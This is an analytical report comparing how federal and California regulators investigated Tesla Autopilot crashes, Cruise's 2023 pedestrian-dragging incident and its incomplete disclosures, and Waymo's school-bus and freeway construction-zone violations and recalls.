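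| Feature | NHTSA, January 2017 | NTSB, September 2017 | NHTSA, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the driver's hands | Tesla had strengthened it, and no defect was apparent | An ineffective way to keep drivers engaged | Too weak for what Autopilot let drivers do |
| Use in unsuitable conditions | The driver's responsibility | The car should prevent it | Part of a pattern of foreseeable misuse |
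| The name "Autopilot" | Outside the scope of the investigation | Two board members warned that it could mislead drivers | May lead drivers to trust the system too much |

NHTSA also treated crash rates with more care. Tesla's cars mainly report crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, but NHTSA found that airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police record. It therefore gave weight to the circumstances of individual crashes instead of relying on a simple comparison of rates.

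NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million cars. The company accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised more effective warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation, EA22-002, on 25 April 2024.

The same day, NHTSA opened a recall query, a follow-up investigation into whether the repair works. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types in cars that already had the new software. Tesla had told NHTSA that part of the repair took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

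In January 2026 Tesla reported that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99%, had received the software repair, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers are paying more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query.

### Different questions, different data or different willingness to act?

The agencies probably reached different findings in 2017 because they were answering different legal questions. The NTSB had to explain one crash, while NHTSA had to decide whether two car models had a safety defect, which it might have had to prove in court. Both findings could be right, since the brakes could have worked as designed in a car whose design let the driver stop watching the road.

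This explains why the NTSB never called Autopilot defective, but it does less to explain why NHTSA found nothing wrong in its first investigation. In 2017, NHTSA acknowledged that foreseeable misuse could be a defect, asked Tesla about it and accepted Tesla's safeguards. In its second investigation, it applied the same legal test to the same product and reached the opposite conclusion. Its public position on drivers had not changed either. Fortune (2022) quoted NHTSA saying that every available vehicle required a human driver in control at all times, and that state laws held that driver responsible.

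Differences in data do not explain the agencies' different findings in 2017 very well, because NHTSA had more data than the NTSB. The NTSB was studying one car, while NHTSA had used subpoenas to get logs and images from other Autopilot crashes. Both agencies depended on Tesla for the information.

Data helps explain why NHTSA later changed its mind. In most of the crashes it reviewed for the 2017 report, the driver had less than three seconds to react, so Williston looked like an exception. By 2024 it had found dozens of crashes in which the driver had five seconds or more. A June 2021 order requiring carmakers to report crashes had brought in 510 of the 956 cases. But NHTSA could have looked for such a pattern sooner, because its detailed analysis goes back to crashes in early 2018 and it had the power to demand Tesla's records throughout.

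The remaining explanation is that NHTSA was less willing to act. Willingness is difficult to measure from outside, but the evidence is fairly strong. NHTSA closed the first case in under seven months without going beyond the preliminary stage. It published a favourable statistic that its conclusion did not depend on, then resisted releasing the data behind it. For four and a half years it opened no new defect investigation into Autopilot, although the NTSB published its concerns in 2017 and asked for such an evaluation in 2020.

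NHTSA then became more demanding. When Tesla updated Autopilot in 2021 to recognise emergency lights better, the agency asked why the company had not issued a recall. Its current investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility also applies a stricter standard than Autopilot faced in 2017, because NHTSA (2026) is judging whether the warnings come early enough as well as whether the system works as designed.

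The legal difference probably mattered least. The other two are harder to separate because the reporting order and the second investigation came within two months of each other. The new data may have persuaded NHTSA to act, or NHTSA may have already decided to act and then sought data.

### Was the duplication worth it?

Having two agencies investigate the Williston crash was arguably wasteful. Both reconstructed it, and both needed Tesla's data to do so. Their estimates of how long the truck was visible differed, but the difference did not affect their findings. The NTSB can investigate only a few road crashes, so each time it repeats another agency's work, some other crash goes unexamined. The public also got mixed messages, first that regulators had found no defect and crashes were down 40%, and then that the design had contributed to a death. Tesla could cite whichever agency's finding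 suited it.

The NTSB's main achievement was to reach a better answer than NHTSA on the most important question, more than six years before the recall. Without the board, the only federal finding on Autopilot's design for most of that time would have been NHTSA's closing report. All 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA later counted happened after the NTSB published its Williston findings. It is uncertain how many of them an earlier recall would have prevented, because crashes continued after the actual recall.

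The NTSB had missed the Williston crash and might not have investigated it without NHTSA's case.

But a check is of limited use if nobody has to respond to it. Tesla did not answer the NTSB's recommendations, and NHTSA attributes its second investigation to the crashes with emergency vehicles, not to anything the NTSB had asked for. The NTSB may have been right and still had little influence on the outcome.

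On balance the second investigation was worth having, mostly for its analysis. The agencies could have shared one crash reconstruction and one set of logs and still disagreed about what Tesla owed an inattentive driver. Sharing that evidence would not have been enough to correct the 40% figure, though. Neither agency published a re-examination of it, and the public learned of the error only because a private firm spent almost two years obtaining the data.

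## Who established the facts of the Cruise crash in San Francisco?

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. For more than two weeks, the authorities dealing with Cruise did not all have the same evidence, whereas the two federal agencies that examined Autopilot had much the same evidence and judged it differently. At least five authorities opened inquiries into the Cruise crash, but the only detailed public accounts of what happened came from firms that Cruise had hired.

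### Two permits for one taxi

A company needs permission from two state agencies to run a commercial driverless taxi service in California. The DMV decides whether a car may use public roads without a driver. It issues separate permits for testing and for deployment, meaning use by the public, and it can suspend either one if it judges the vehicles unsafe. The CPUC regulates transport for hire, so it decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023, it allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge fares in San Francisco at any time of day (CPUC, 2023).

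The CPUC relies heavily on the DMV. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which opened its case against Cruise, sets out the rules it adopted in November 2020. A company must hold a DMV permit before it can use its CPUC permit. Whenever it sends the DMV a report required by DMV regulations, it must send the CPUC a copy at the same time. If the DMV suspends its permit, the company's authority to carry passengers lapses too. The CPUC can keep a company off the road even after the DMV lifts its own suspension.

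Cities do not issue permits for driverless cars, so they cannot withhold them. San Francisco opposed Waymo's approval in a filing published by SFMTA, its transport agency. The city complained that driverless cars had impeded its emergency crews more than 50 times by 7 August 2023, and argued that the CPUC had nevertheless imposed no conditions to limit such incidents.

At the time, California required companies to file a DMV collision form, with a written description of the accident, for cars on a testing permit. The state has since changed its rules. The taxi in the October crash was running on a deployment permit, so Cruise concluded that it did not have to file the form. On that reading, the DMV would receive no written account of the crash, and the CPUC would receive no copy. NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting imposed the clearest duty to describe the crash in writing.

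### The crash

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, wrote the fullest technical account. Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version with the CPUC, along with a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

At about 9:29 p.m., the taxi and a Nissan Sentra set off side by side from a red light and crossed Market Street. A pedestrian crossing on the far side against the signal had cleared the taxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It started braking a quarter of a second before the impact, slowing from 19.1 to 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

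The taxi then stopped for less than a tenth of a second, moved off again and reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath it. Exponent traced this second movement to the software that locates collisions on the car. The laser sensors detected only her raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. Cruise had programmed the car to stop at once after a frontal collision with a pedestrian but to pull over after a side collision. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but a map error kept it from detecting this. It finally stopped because the system treated a wheel turning out of step with the others as a fault.

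Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. The Nissan's driver therefore bears most of the blame for the first part of the accident, and Cruise's software for the last 20 feet. Cruise's disputes with its regulators were almost entirely about those 20 feet.

The police followed the taxi back to Cruise's premises and let the company keep it, though they could have impounded it, in exchange for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. Cruise began downloading the car's recordings at about 1:30 a.m. From then on, the company held the complete record, and every authority depended on it for a copy.

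### Who knew what, and when

Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, its director of systems integrity, told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved after the collision, and confirmed that he believed the pedestrian was underneath it. By 6:28 a.m., staff had a 45-second recording from nine cameras, which Cruise called the full video, that showed the whole incident. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed its regulators that morning. Senior managers decided not to correct the company's first public statement, and press officers kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

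Cruise then briefed the authorities separately:

| Authority | What Cruise told or showed it on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30 a.m. The recording stopped or cut out before the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Meeting at 11:30 a.m. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the two sides dispute how much of the video played | 13 October |
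| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30 p.m. The caller did not mention the dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | Video call at 3:30 p.m. Wood played the full video up to six times, and Cruise answered questions about the dragging | Watched it on 3 October |

The agencies that could not suspend Cruise's permits got the clearest account of the crash. After watching the video, a fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had. Neither the DMV nor the CPUC was on that call. If the agencies had been briefed together, all of them would have learned about the dragging from that exchange on the first day.

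NHTSA's officials missed the dragging on their call with Cruise, although the company had prepared to discuss it. In a planning meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". But the team had decided to play the video and wait for questions, and the officials did not ask about the dragging because they had not seen it. Cruise sent the agency the recording that afternoon. About an hour later, it filed the written report that the Standing General Order requires within a day. The report covered the collision but left out the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report and sent it to two lawyers who did, and neither added it. The ten-day update also left it out.

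The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. That agency was probably not the CPUC, which knew even less than the DMV. NHTSA and the three city departments had seen the recording, and on 6 October *Forbes* published a city politician's account of the dragging. On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise for the footage from all nine cameras. Cruise's staff, who had legal concerns, debated what to hand over and when. On 13 October, they instead showed the DMV a six-camera video without the angles that best captured the dragging. The officials rejected it, and Cruise uploaded the full video the same day.

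The CPUC asked Cruise for information and video on 5 October and gave it 14 days to reply. On 11 October, the CPUC's licensing staff met the DMV and learned that the DMV was trying to get a longer video. On 18 October, the staff met Cruise, whose representative promised a video but again did not mention the dragging. The video arrived on 19 October, the last day allowed. Cruise's written answers described the car pulling over but did not mention that the pedestrian was underneath it.

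The CPUC later held Cruise responsible for withholding information for 15 days. The CPUC's own deadline caused part of that delay, although Cruise could have corrected its account by phone on any of those days. The authorities seem to have done little to help one another. NHTSA had the recording ten days before the DMV and 16 days before the CPUC, but both state agencies got their copies from Cruise. NHTSA had labelled its request for the recording "CBI", a common abbreviation for confidential business information, so confidentiality rules may have discouraged it from sharing the recording.

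NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 16 October, covering the crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. The CPUC suspended the company's permit to carry passengers soon afterwards, as KQED reported.

### Did Cruise play the whole video?

The California DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit that the footage it saw on 3 October ended with the car's first stop, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. It suspended the permit on the legal grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that the cars were not safe for public use.

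Cruise's managers insisted they had shown the DMV everything. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, told the DMV's director so on the morning of the suspension. According to Quinn Emanuel, all but one of the Cruise employees who attended said Wood had played the full video, though some could not say whether it ran to the end. Several blamed his internet connection, which made the picture freeze or go blank. Cruise's security staff examined his computer but could not tell which version he had played. Wood said the history in his media player listed only the full video.

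Other details give Cruise some support. The DMV's letter of 10 October asked for nine camera views, and Cruise's staff recalled an official objecting on 13 October that the six-camera video was not the one the DMV had seen. The officials therefore probably saw at least part of a nine-camera recording on 3 October, but this does not show that they saw the end of it.

Comments DMV staff made before the dispute also support the DMV's account. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023), the CPUC analyst who dealt with Cruise, recalled that on 11 October, five days before the DMV accused Cruise of hiding the dragging, DMV staff had described wanting a longer video than the one Cruise had shared. The one dissenter among Cruise's employees agreed with the DMV. A Cruise employee who took notes during the meeting recorded no connection problems, which slightly weakens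 the company's explanation. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, was sitting with the DMV's director and said he left without knowing about the dragging, so the officials could have missed it too.

Most likely, Wood tried to play the full video and the DMV's officials did not see or take in its last part. Quinn Emanuel reached much the same conclusion, but called the question "beside the point" because Cruise indisputably never told the DMV in words that its car had dragged someone. This seems right as a judgment of Cruise's conduct. The question matters more for the charge of misrepresentation, because playing an incomplete video on purpose would be worse than relying on a bad internet connection.

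Cruise and the CPUC had a similar disagreement about their phone call. Jose Alvarado, who made the call for Cruise, said he offered to play the full video and Kong declined. Kong swore that he made no such offer and that he told her the car had stopped immediately. Quinn Emanuel found support for Alvarado in a comment that a senior colleague of his wrote on 10 October, before the dispute with the CPUC began, but she may only have been repeating what Alvarado had told her. Dilgassa (2023), the CPUC's enforcement analyst, also swore that she received no unprompted offer of video, although she dealt with Cruise only through the formal data request.

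The CPUC scheduled a hearing for February 2024 where Cruise's representatives would have had to answer questions under oath. After Cruise offered to settle, the judge postponed the hearing, and the CPUC eventually approved a settlement, so no public hearing tested the two accounts of the call against each other.

### The investigation that Cruise commissioned

Most of what the public knows about those weeks comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel. Cruise hired the firm on 25 October, the day after the suspension, to examine the company's dealings with regulators. The firm represented both Cruise and GM. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including internal chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise published the report in January 2024, after a CPUC judge ordered the company to file it along with any settlement.

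Quinn Emanuel was harsh about Cruise's competence, blaming poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on proving that the Nissan had caused the accident. It also criticised the plan to let the video "speak for itself" and found that no single person had been in charge of telling the authorities what had happened. It was more lenient on the most damaging question, finding that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. It argued mainly that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent the recording to NHTSA on the same day and played it repeatedly to city officials.

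The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Cruise's staff were not acting on one plan, so one group could have hoped the DMV would not notice the dragging while another sent the file to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel itself found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice it.

The firm acknowledged that it interviewed no regulators, so its account of each meeting rests mainly on the company's recollections and notes. It also acknowledged that it could not interview some of the contractors who had been at the scene, or two remote operators who, according to a colleague's notes, had seen the car move. Some of these people had lost their jobs in the layoffs Cruise announced in December 2023 and declined or did not reply. The firm's remit did not cover whether Cruise's cars were safe.

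The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, made further objections:

- Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported none of GM's, although GM was also its client. The firm mentioned only in passing that GM had urged Cruise to include the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA.
- The review was unfinished, and witnesses were missing partly because Cruise had just dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff.
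- The firm described how Cruise misled reporters but "pull[ed] its punches" in its conclusions. Smith thought that misleading the public had become intentional at some point.
- Cruise had blacked out much of Exponent's technical analysis, including the number of cameras on the car.

The omission of GM is hard to justify, because readers cannot tell when the parent company learned of the dragging or what it advised before November. The little the firm did write about GM reflects well on GM. The objection about missing witnesses is also serious, because the remote operators could have said what Cruise knew on the night of the crash. It matters less for the meetings on 3 October, because the chat messages prove that Cruise knew about the dragging by then.

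Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions, but its blog post described the finding about intent as covering its "oral briefings on October 3". The firm's finding was broader, and Cruise's written reports later led to a criminal charge.

### What the authorities punished

| Authority | Outcome | Conduct it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspended both driverless permits in October 2023, with no fine | The car's second movement, and Cruise's failure to disclose it |
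| CPUC | Suspended the passenger permit in October 2023, and approved a $112,500 penalty in June 2024 | The suspension followed the DMV's. The penalty was for 15 days of withheld information |
| NHTSA | Recall of 950 vehicles, which Cruise filed in November 2023 | The software that could make a car pull over after hitting a pedestrian |
| NHTSA | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
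| Justice Department | Deferred prosecution with a $500,000 fine in November 2024 | A false record given to NHTSA |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Inquiry under way in January 2024 | Cruise did not say what it covered |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise failed to disclose rather than for how its car drove. The pedestrian received an $8 million settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

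The CPUC's case was entirely about disclosure. It accused Cruise of giving an incomplete account on 3 October and of falsely claiming, in a blog post on 24 October, to have "proactively shared" the full video. It did not need to prove intent, since its rules treat misleading the commission by omission as a violation. Cruise first offered $75,000 and asked for mediation. A judge refused mediation as unproductive, according to CPUC (2024), and Cruise raised its offer to $112,500. This was the maximum on the scale for passenger carriers, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). The CPUC's ruling had also cited a scale for public utilities of up to $100,000 per offence, which the settlement did not use. NBC Bay Area reported that Cruise also agreed to send the CPUC reports of its collisions in California and that its passenger permit remained suspended.

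NHTSA punished the omissions in Cruise's written reports, even though it had the video before the first report arrived. Cruise's staff had argued internally that the reports were only meant to notify NHTSA of a crash. But the form required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and Cruise did not include the dragging in a report until 3 November. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the company also had to report every 90 days on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety benchmarks, for at least two years. These reports gave NHTSA regular information about how the cars were driving, but the order left the defect investigation open and did not determine whether the cars were defective.

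Federal prosecutors went further than either regulator and reached an agreement in which Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The record was the same one-day report. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement during its three-year term.

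Cruise's admission is difficult to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. Prosecutors may have had better evidence, because the FBI and the Transportation Department's inspector general investigated the case, and Cruise gave them privileged documents and access to witnesses. But a company may admit a charge because a settlement costs less than a trial. The admission shows that Cruise accepted the accusation, but it does not identify which employee intended what. Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for conducting an internal investigation and publishing its findings, so the Quinn Emanuel report both embarrassed and helped the company.

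NHTSA and the prosecutors penalised the same omission seven weeks apart. Justice Department policy discourages duplicate fines, but a criminal charge covers intent, which NHTSA's order did not. Neither penalty was large for a company that GM controlled. The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than all the fines, because it stopped the company from running driverless cars in California.

The suspension is also the main exception to the pattern, because the DMV acted partly on how the car had behaved. The recall dealt with the driving alone. Both measures were meant to prevent another accident. The fines were easier to justify on disclosure. The authorities could compare what Cruise knew at a given hour with what it later wrote or said, whereas fining it for the driving would have required showing that the software broke a specific rule. The CPUC had even less scope to judge the software because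 its authority covers passenger service, and the taxi had no passenger.

### Did any authority publish its own account of the cause?

None of the authorities' published outcomes contains an independent investigation of why the car moved off with a woman underneath it.

The DMV described what the car did but not why, and required a root-cause analysis from Cruise before it would consider lifting the suspension. The CPUC took its facts about the crash from the DMV. In the recall notice NHTSA published, Cruise explained that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. NHTSA's defect investigation could have produced an independent finding, but it was still open when the agency signed the consent order almost a year after the crash. Prosecutors' only explanation was that the car had not detected the pedestrian beneath it. The police decided that the Nissan's driver was most at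 fault for the first collision. The NTSB was not among the agencies that Cruise listed as investigating it in January 2024.

In comments on the proposed settlement, published by SFMTA, San Francisco urged the CPUC to gather more information or hold the hearing it had originally planned. The CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist.

Exponent described its analysis of the crash as independent and third-party. It inspected the car, reviewed the car's data and found that the car had misjudged the impact and that its map contained an error. Cruise reported that these findings matched its own. They are probably correct, since they explain the car's movements in detail and Cruise had no obvious reason to invent a map error. But Cruise chose Exponent, supplied the information it worked from and provided the software for viewing the car's data, and Exponent stated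 that it could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of that material. Cruise then removed what it considered confidential before publishing, apparently including the title of a section on the car's response after the collision. As a result, outside engineers cannot check much of the work behind the findings.

An authority with its own engineers could have tested Exponent's explanation against the original recordings. It could also have asked whether other companies' cars might mistake a frontal impact for a side one, or pull over without checking for a person underneath. The recall fixed the software in Cruise's cars, but neither the penalties nor the suspensions required any other operator to look for the same fault.

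## How is the work divided when Waymo's cars break the rules?

Driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children and driven into freeway lanes closed for construction. Cars can do this without hitting anything, so the duty to report crashes, which mattered so much in the Cruise case, often does not apply. After each problem, Waymo updated its software and filed a federal recall, but its cars then did much the same thing again. Both federal agencies became involved in the school bus incidents, which happened in Georgia and Texas, and the California DMV restricted the freeway driving.

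### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, past the extended stop arm. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a bus that month. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of a media report. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only the Atlanta incident, but the agency thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

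Waymo gave its explanation in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to block priority vehicles such as buses. A software release on 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, after the rate of these events had risen. Waymo sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

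By then the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. It asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children got on and off buses. According to The Robot Report, the district's letter said that five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured it that a software update would solve the problem, although some of the five may have happened before every car had the update. The district could not require Waymo to stop, and Waymo declined the request, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

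NHTSA had more leverage. On 24 November, the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times, had a fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to file one. The cars already had the new software, but the recall put the company's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

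On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 cars to find out whether it had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents. NHTSA did not publish the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how large the majority is or how the number of incidents compares with the miles driven. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

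The public counts differ because they measure different things. Waymo's recall notice mentions 12 police citations, while the schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. A camera on a bus can record a violation that no police officer sees.

### What the NTSB found in Austin

The NTSB also opened an investigation, although there had been no crash. It concerns a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a different failure from the one in the recall notice.

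The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then went past. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo car.

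The recall addressed software that misjudged whether the car was blocking the bus. In January the car stopped, but a remote assistant then gave it a wrong answer, which no change to that part of the software could have prevented. The design may still be partly to blame, because the car had enough information to stop and one mistaken reply was able to override that decision. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or established how many of the other incidents involved a remote assistant.

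NHTSA's query could miss part of the problem if it tests only the software. NHTSA's recall powers cover vehicles and their equipment, so it might struggle to treat a badly trained remote assistant in Michigan as a defect in a car in Texas. The NTSB can make recommendations on staffing or training directly to Waymo, though Waymo could ignore them.

The board also had evidence from outside the company, because the school bus had several external cameras, including ones that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Waymo and the school district are the two parties to the investigation, so the district had its own recordings to compare with Waymo's account. The cameras could show what the car did but not why, and the exchange with the remote assistant almost certainly came from Waymo's records.

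Austin's school district reported thousands of illegal passes of stopped school buses that school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison helps in judging how dangerous the cars are, but it does not excuse a failed repair. A faulty software release can also put the same mistake into thousands of cars at once.

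The NTSB later began looking into another passing in Austin, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so NHTSA may have to decide whether the fix was adequate before the NTSB explains what went wrong.

### Freeway construction zones

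In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, Arizona, in six separate events. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars. According to the amended notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The notice does not specify which of these two faults explains which incident. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which acknowledged the recall on 17 June, listed the remedy as still under development. Waymo began returning to freeways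 on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quoted the DMV's spokesman calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both the deployment and the driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

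The DMV's wording matches its regulations, which list an "imminent hazard" among the grounds for revoking a permit, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis of rules the DMV adopted in April 2026. Those rules also let the DMV limit where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, and how many it may run. In 2023 the DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars altogether. It barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep driving on city streets, a limit that is easier to justify when the evidence concerns one type of road.

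The CPUC does not appear to have acted, and it did not need to, because Waymo cannot sell rides on roads that the DMV has closed to it.

NHTSA's recall covered the whole country, but the DMV's order applies only in California. Waymo still paused all its freeway rides, which it offered in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company itself chose to pause them in Florida, Texas and Arizona, and it could restore them there without the DMV's consent.

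The two cases show why a regulator can act faster through a permit than through a recall. The DMV acted within days of the latest incidents and left Waymo to prove that its cars were safe enough to return, whereas NHTSA has to build a case that a defect remains. But a DMV order explains little about a fault. The recall notice, though vague, explained more of the cause than the DMV's public statement did.

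### California's rules since Cruise

The DMV proposed its new rules in April 2025, in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), and adopted them a year later. The main provisions on reporting, data and traffic violations are set out in the DMV's own summary, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), in the regulations themselves, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, and in Covington's analysis:

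| Subject | What the rules require or allow |
|---|---|
| Traffic violations | Since 1 July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must respond within 72 hours |
| Demands for information | The DMV can require a company to answer questions about violations, unpermitted driving or risky behaviour |
| Regular reports | Companies report collisions, mileage, system failures, hard braking, immobilised cars and traffic violations, depending on the permit |
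| Crash data | Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years |
| Remote staff | People who drive or advise the cars remotely must meet licensing and training standards |
| Emergencies | Companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and direct their cars out of a closed area within two minutes |

Companies applying for a deployment permit must also give the DMV copies of the crash reports they sent to NHTSA in the previous year. They must submit a safety case, a documented argument that the car is safe, and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it.

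Covington notes that the rules leave the CPUC's own requirements for robotaxis unchanged. The rules may still help the CPUC, because it gets copies of companies' reports to the DMV, and the DMV now requires more reporting. The standards for remote staff address the kind of error the NTSB described in Austin, but they are California rules and don't apply to Waymo's service in Texas.

### Which of the Cruise failures could happen again?

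A company could still give regulators the full video late. The DMV is better placed than it was, because it has a formal way to demand information and companies must report more about collisions. A short deadline would not have solved the problem in 2023, because the DMV lost a week before it knew what to ask for. The CPUC's 14-day deadline could cause the same delay again, since the new rules don't shorten it.

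The crash-data rule also has a gap, because it covers only the seconds before a collision and Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after one. Cruise had recorded the dragging anyway, but a company that stored only the required minimum might have no data on the worst part of such an accident. A car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a line of cones without hitting anything would not trigger the rule.

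Waymo behaved better after a crash in Santa Monica than Cruise did after its own. When a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school there on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had minor injuries. Prompt reporting alone is not much reassurance, though, because Cruise also spoke to NHTSA within a day and left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

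Agencies still learn of some incidents by chance. NHTSA began its school bus investigation because of a media report, and its email about Austin cited a letter that the school district had sent to Waymo. Its crash-reporting order would not have required Waymo to report either problem, because nobody had crashed. Waymo's safety staff began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April, four weeks before its cars entered the Bay Area construction lanes, and it is unclear whether California's DMV knew of the incidents by then. Companies now have to report traffic violations to the DMV, but these reports do not give Arizona or Texas the same information, and they do little to make the agencies share evidence with one another.

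The public depends mostly on the NTSB for an independent account. For the freeway incidents, the fullest published explanation is Waymo's own, and the DMV has asked Waymo to demonstrate the correction. Outside experts could help the DMV check the correction, but the rules mention them for safety cases, which companies submit to get or change a permit. For the school buses, the NTSB has already published details that Waymo's recall notice could not have contained, because the car passed the bus in Austin a month after Waymo filed the notice. Without the NTSB's investigation, the main public explanation would still be a software fault that Waymo said it had fixed.

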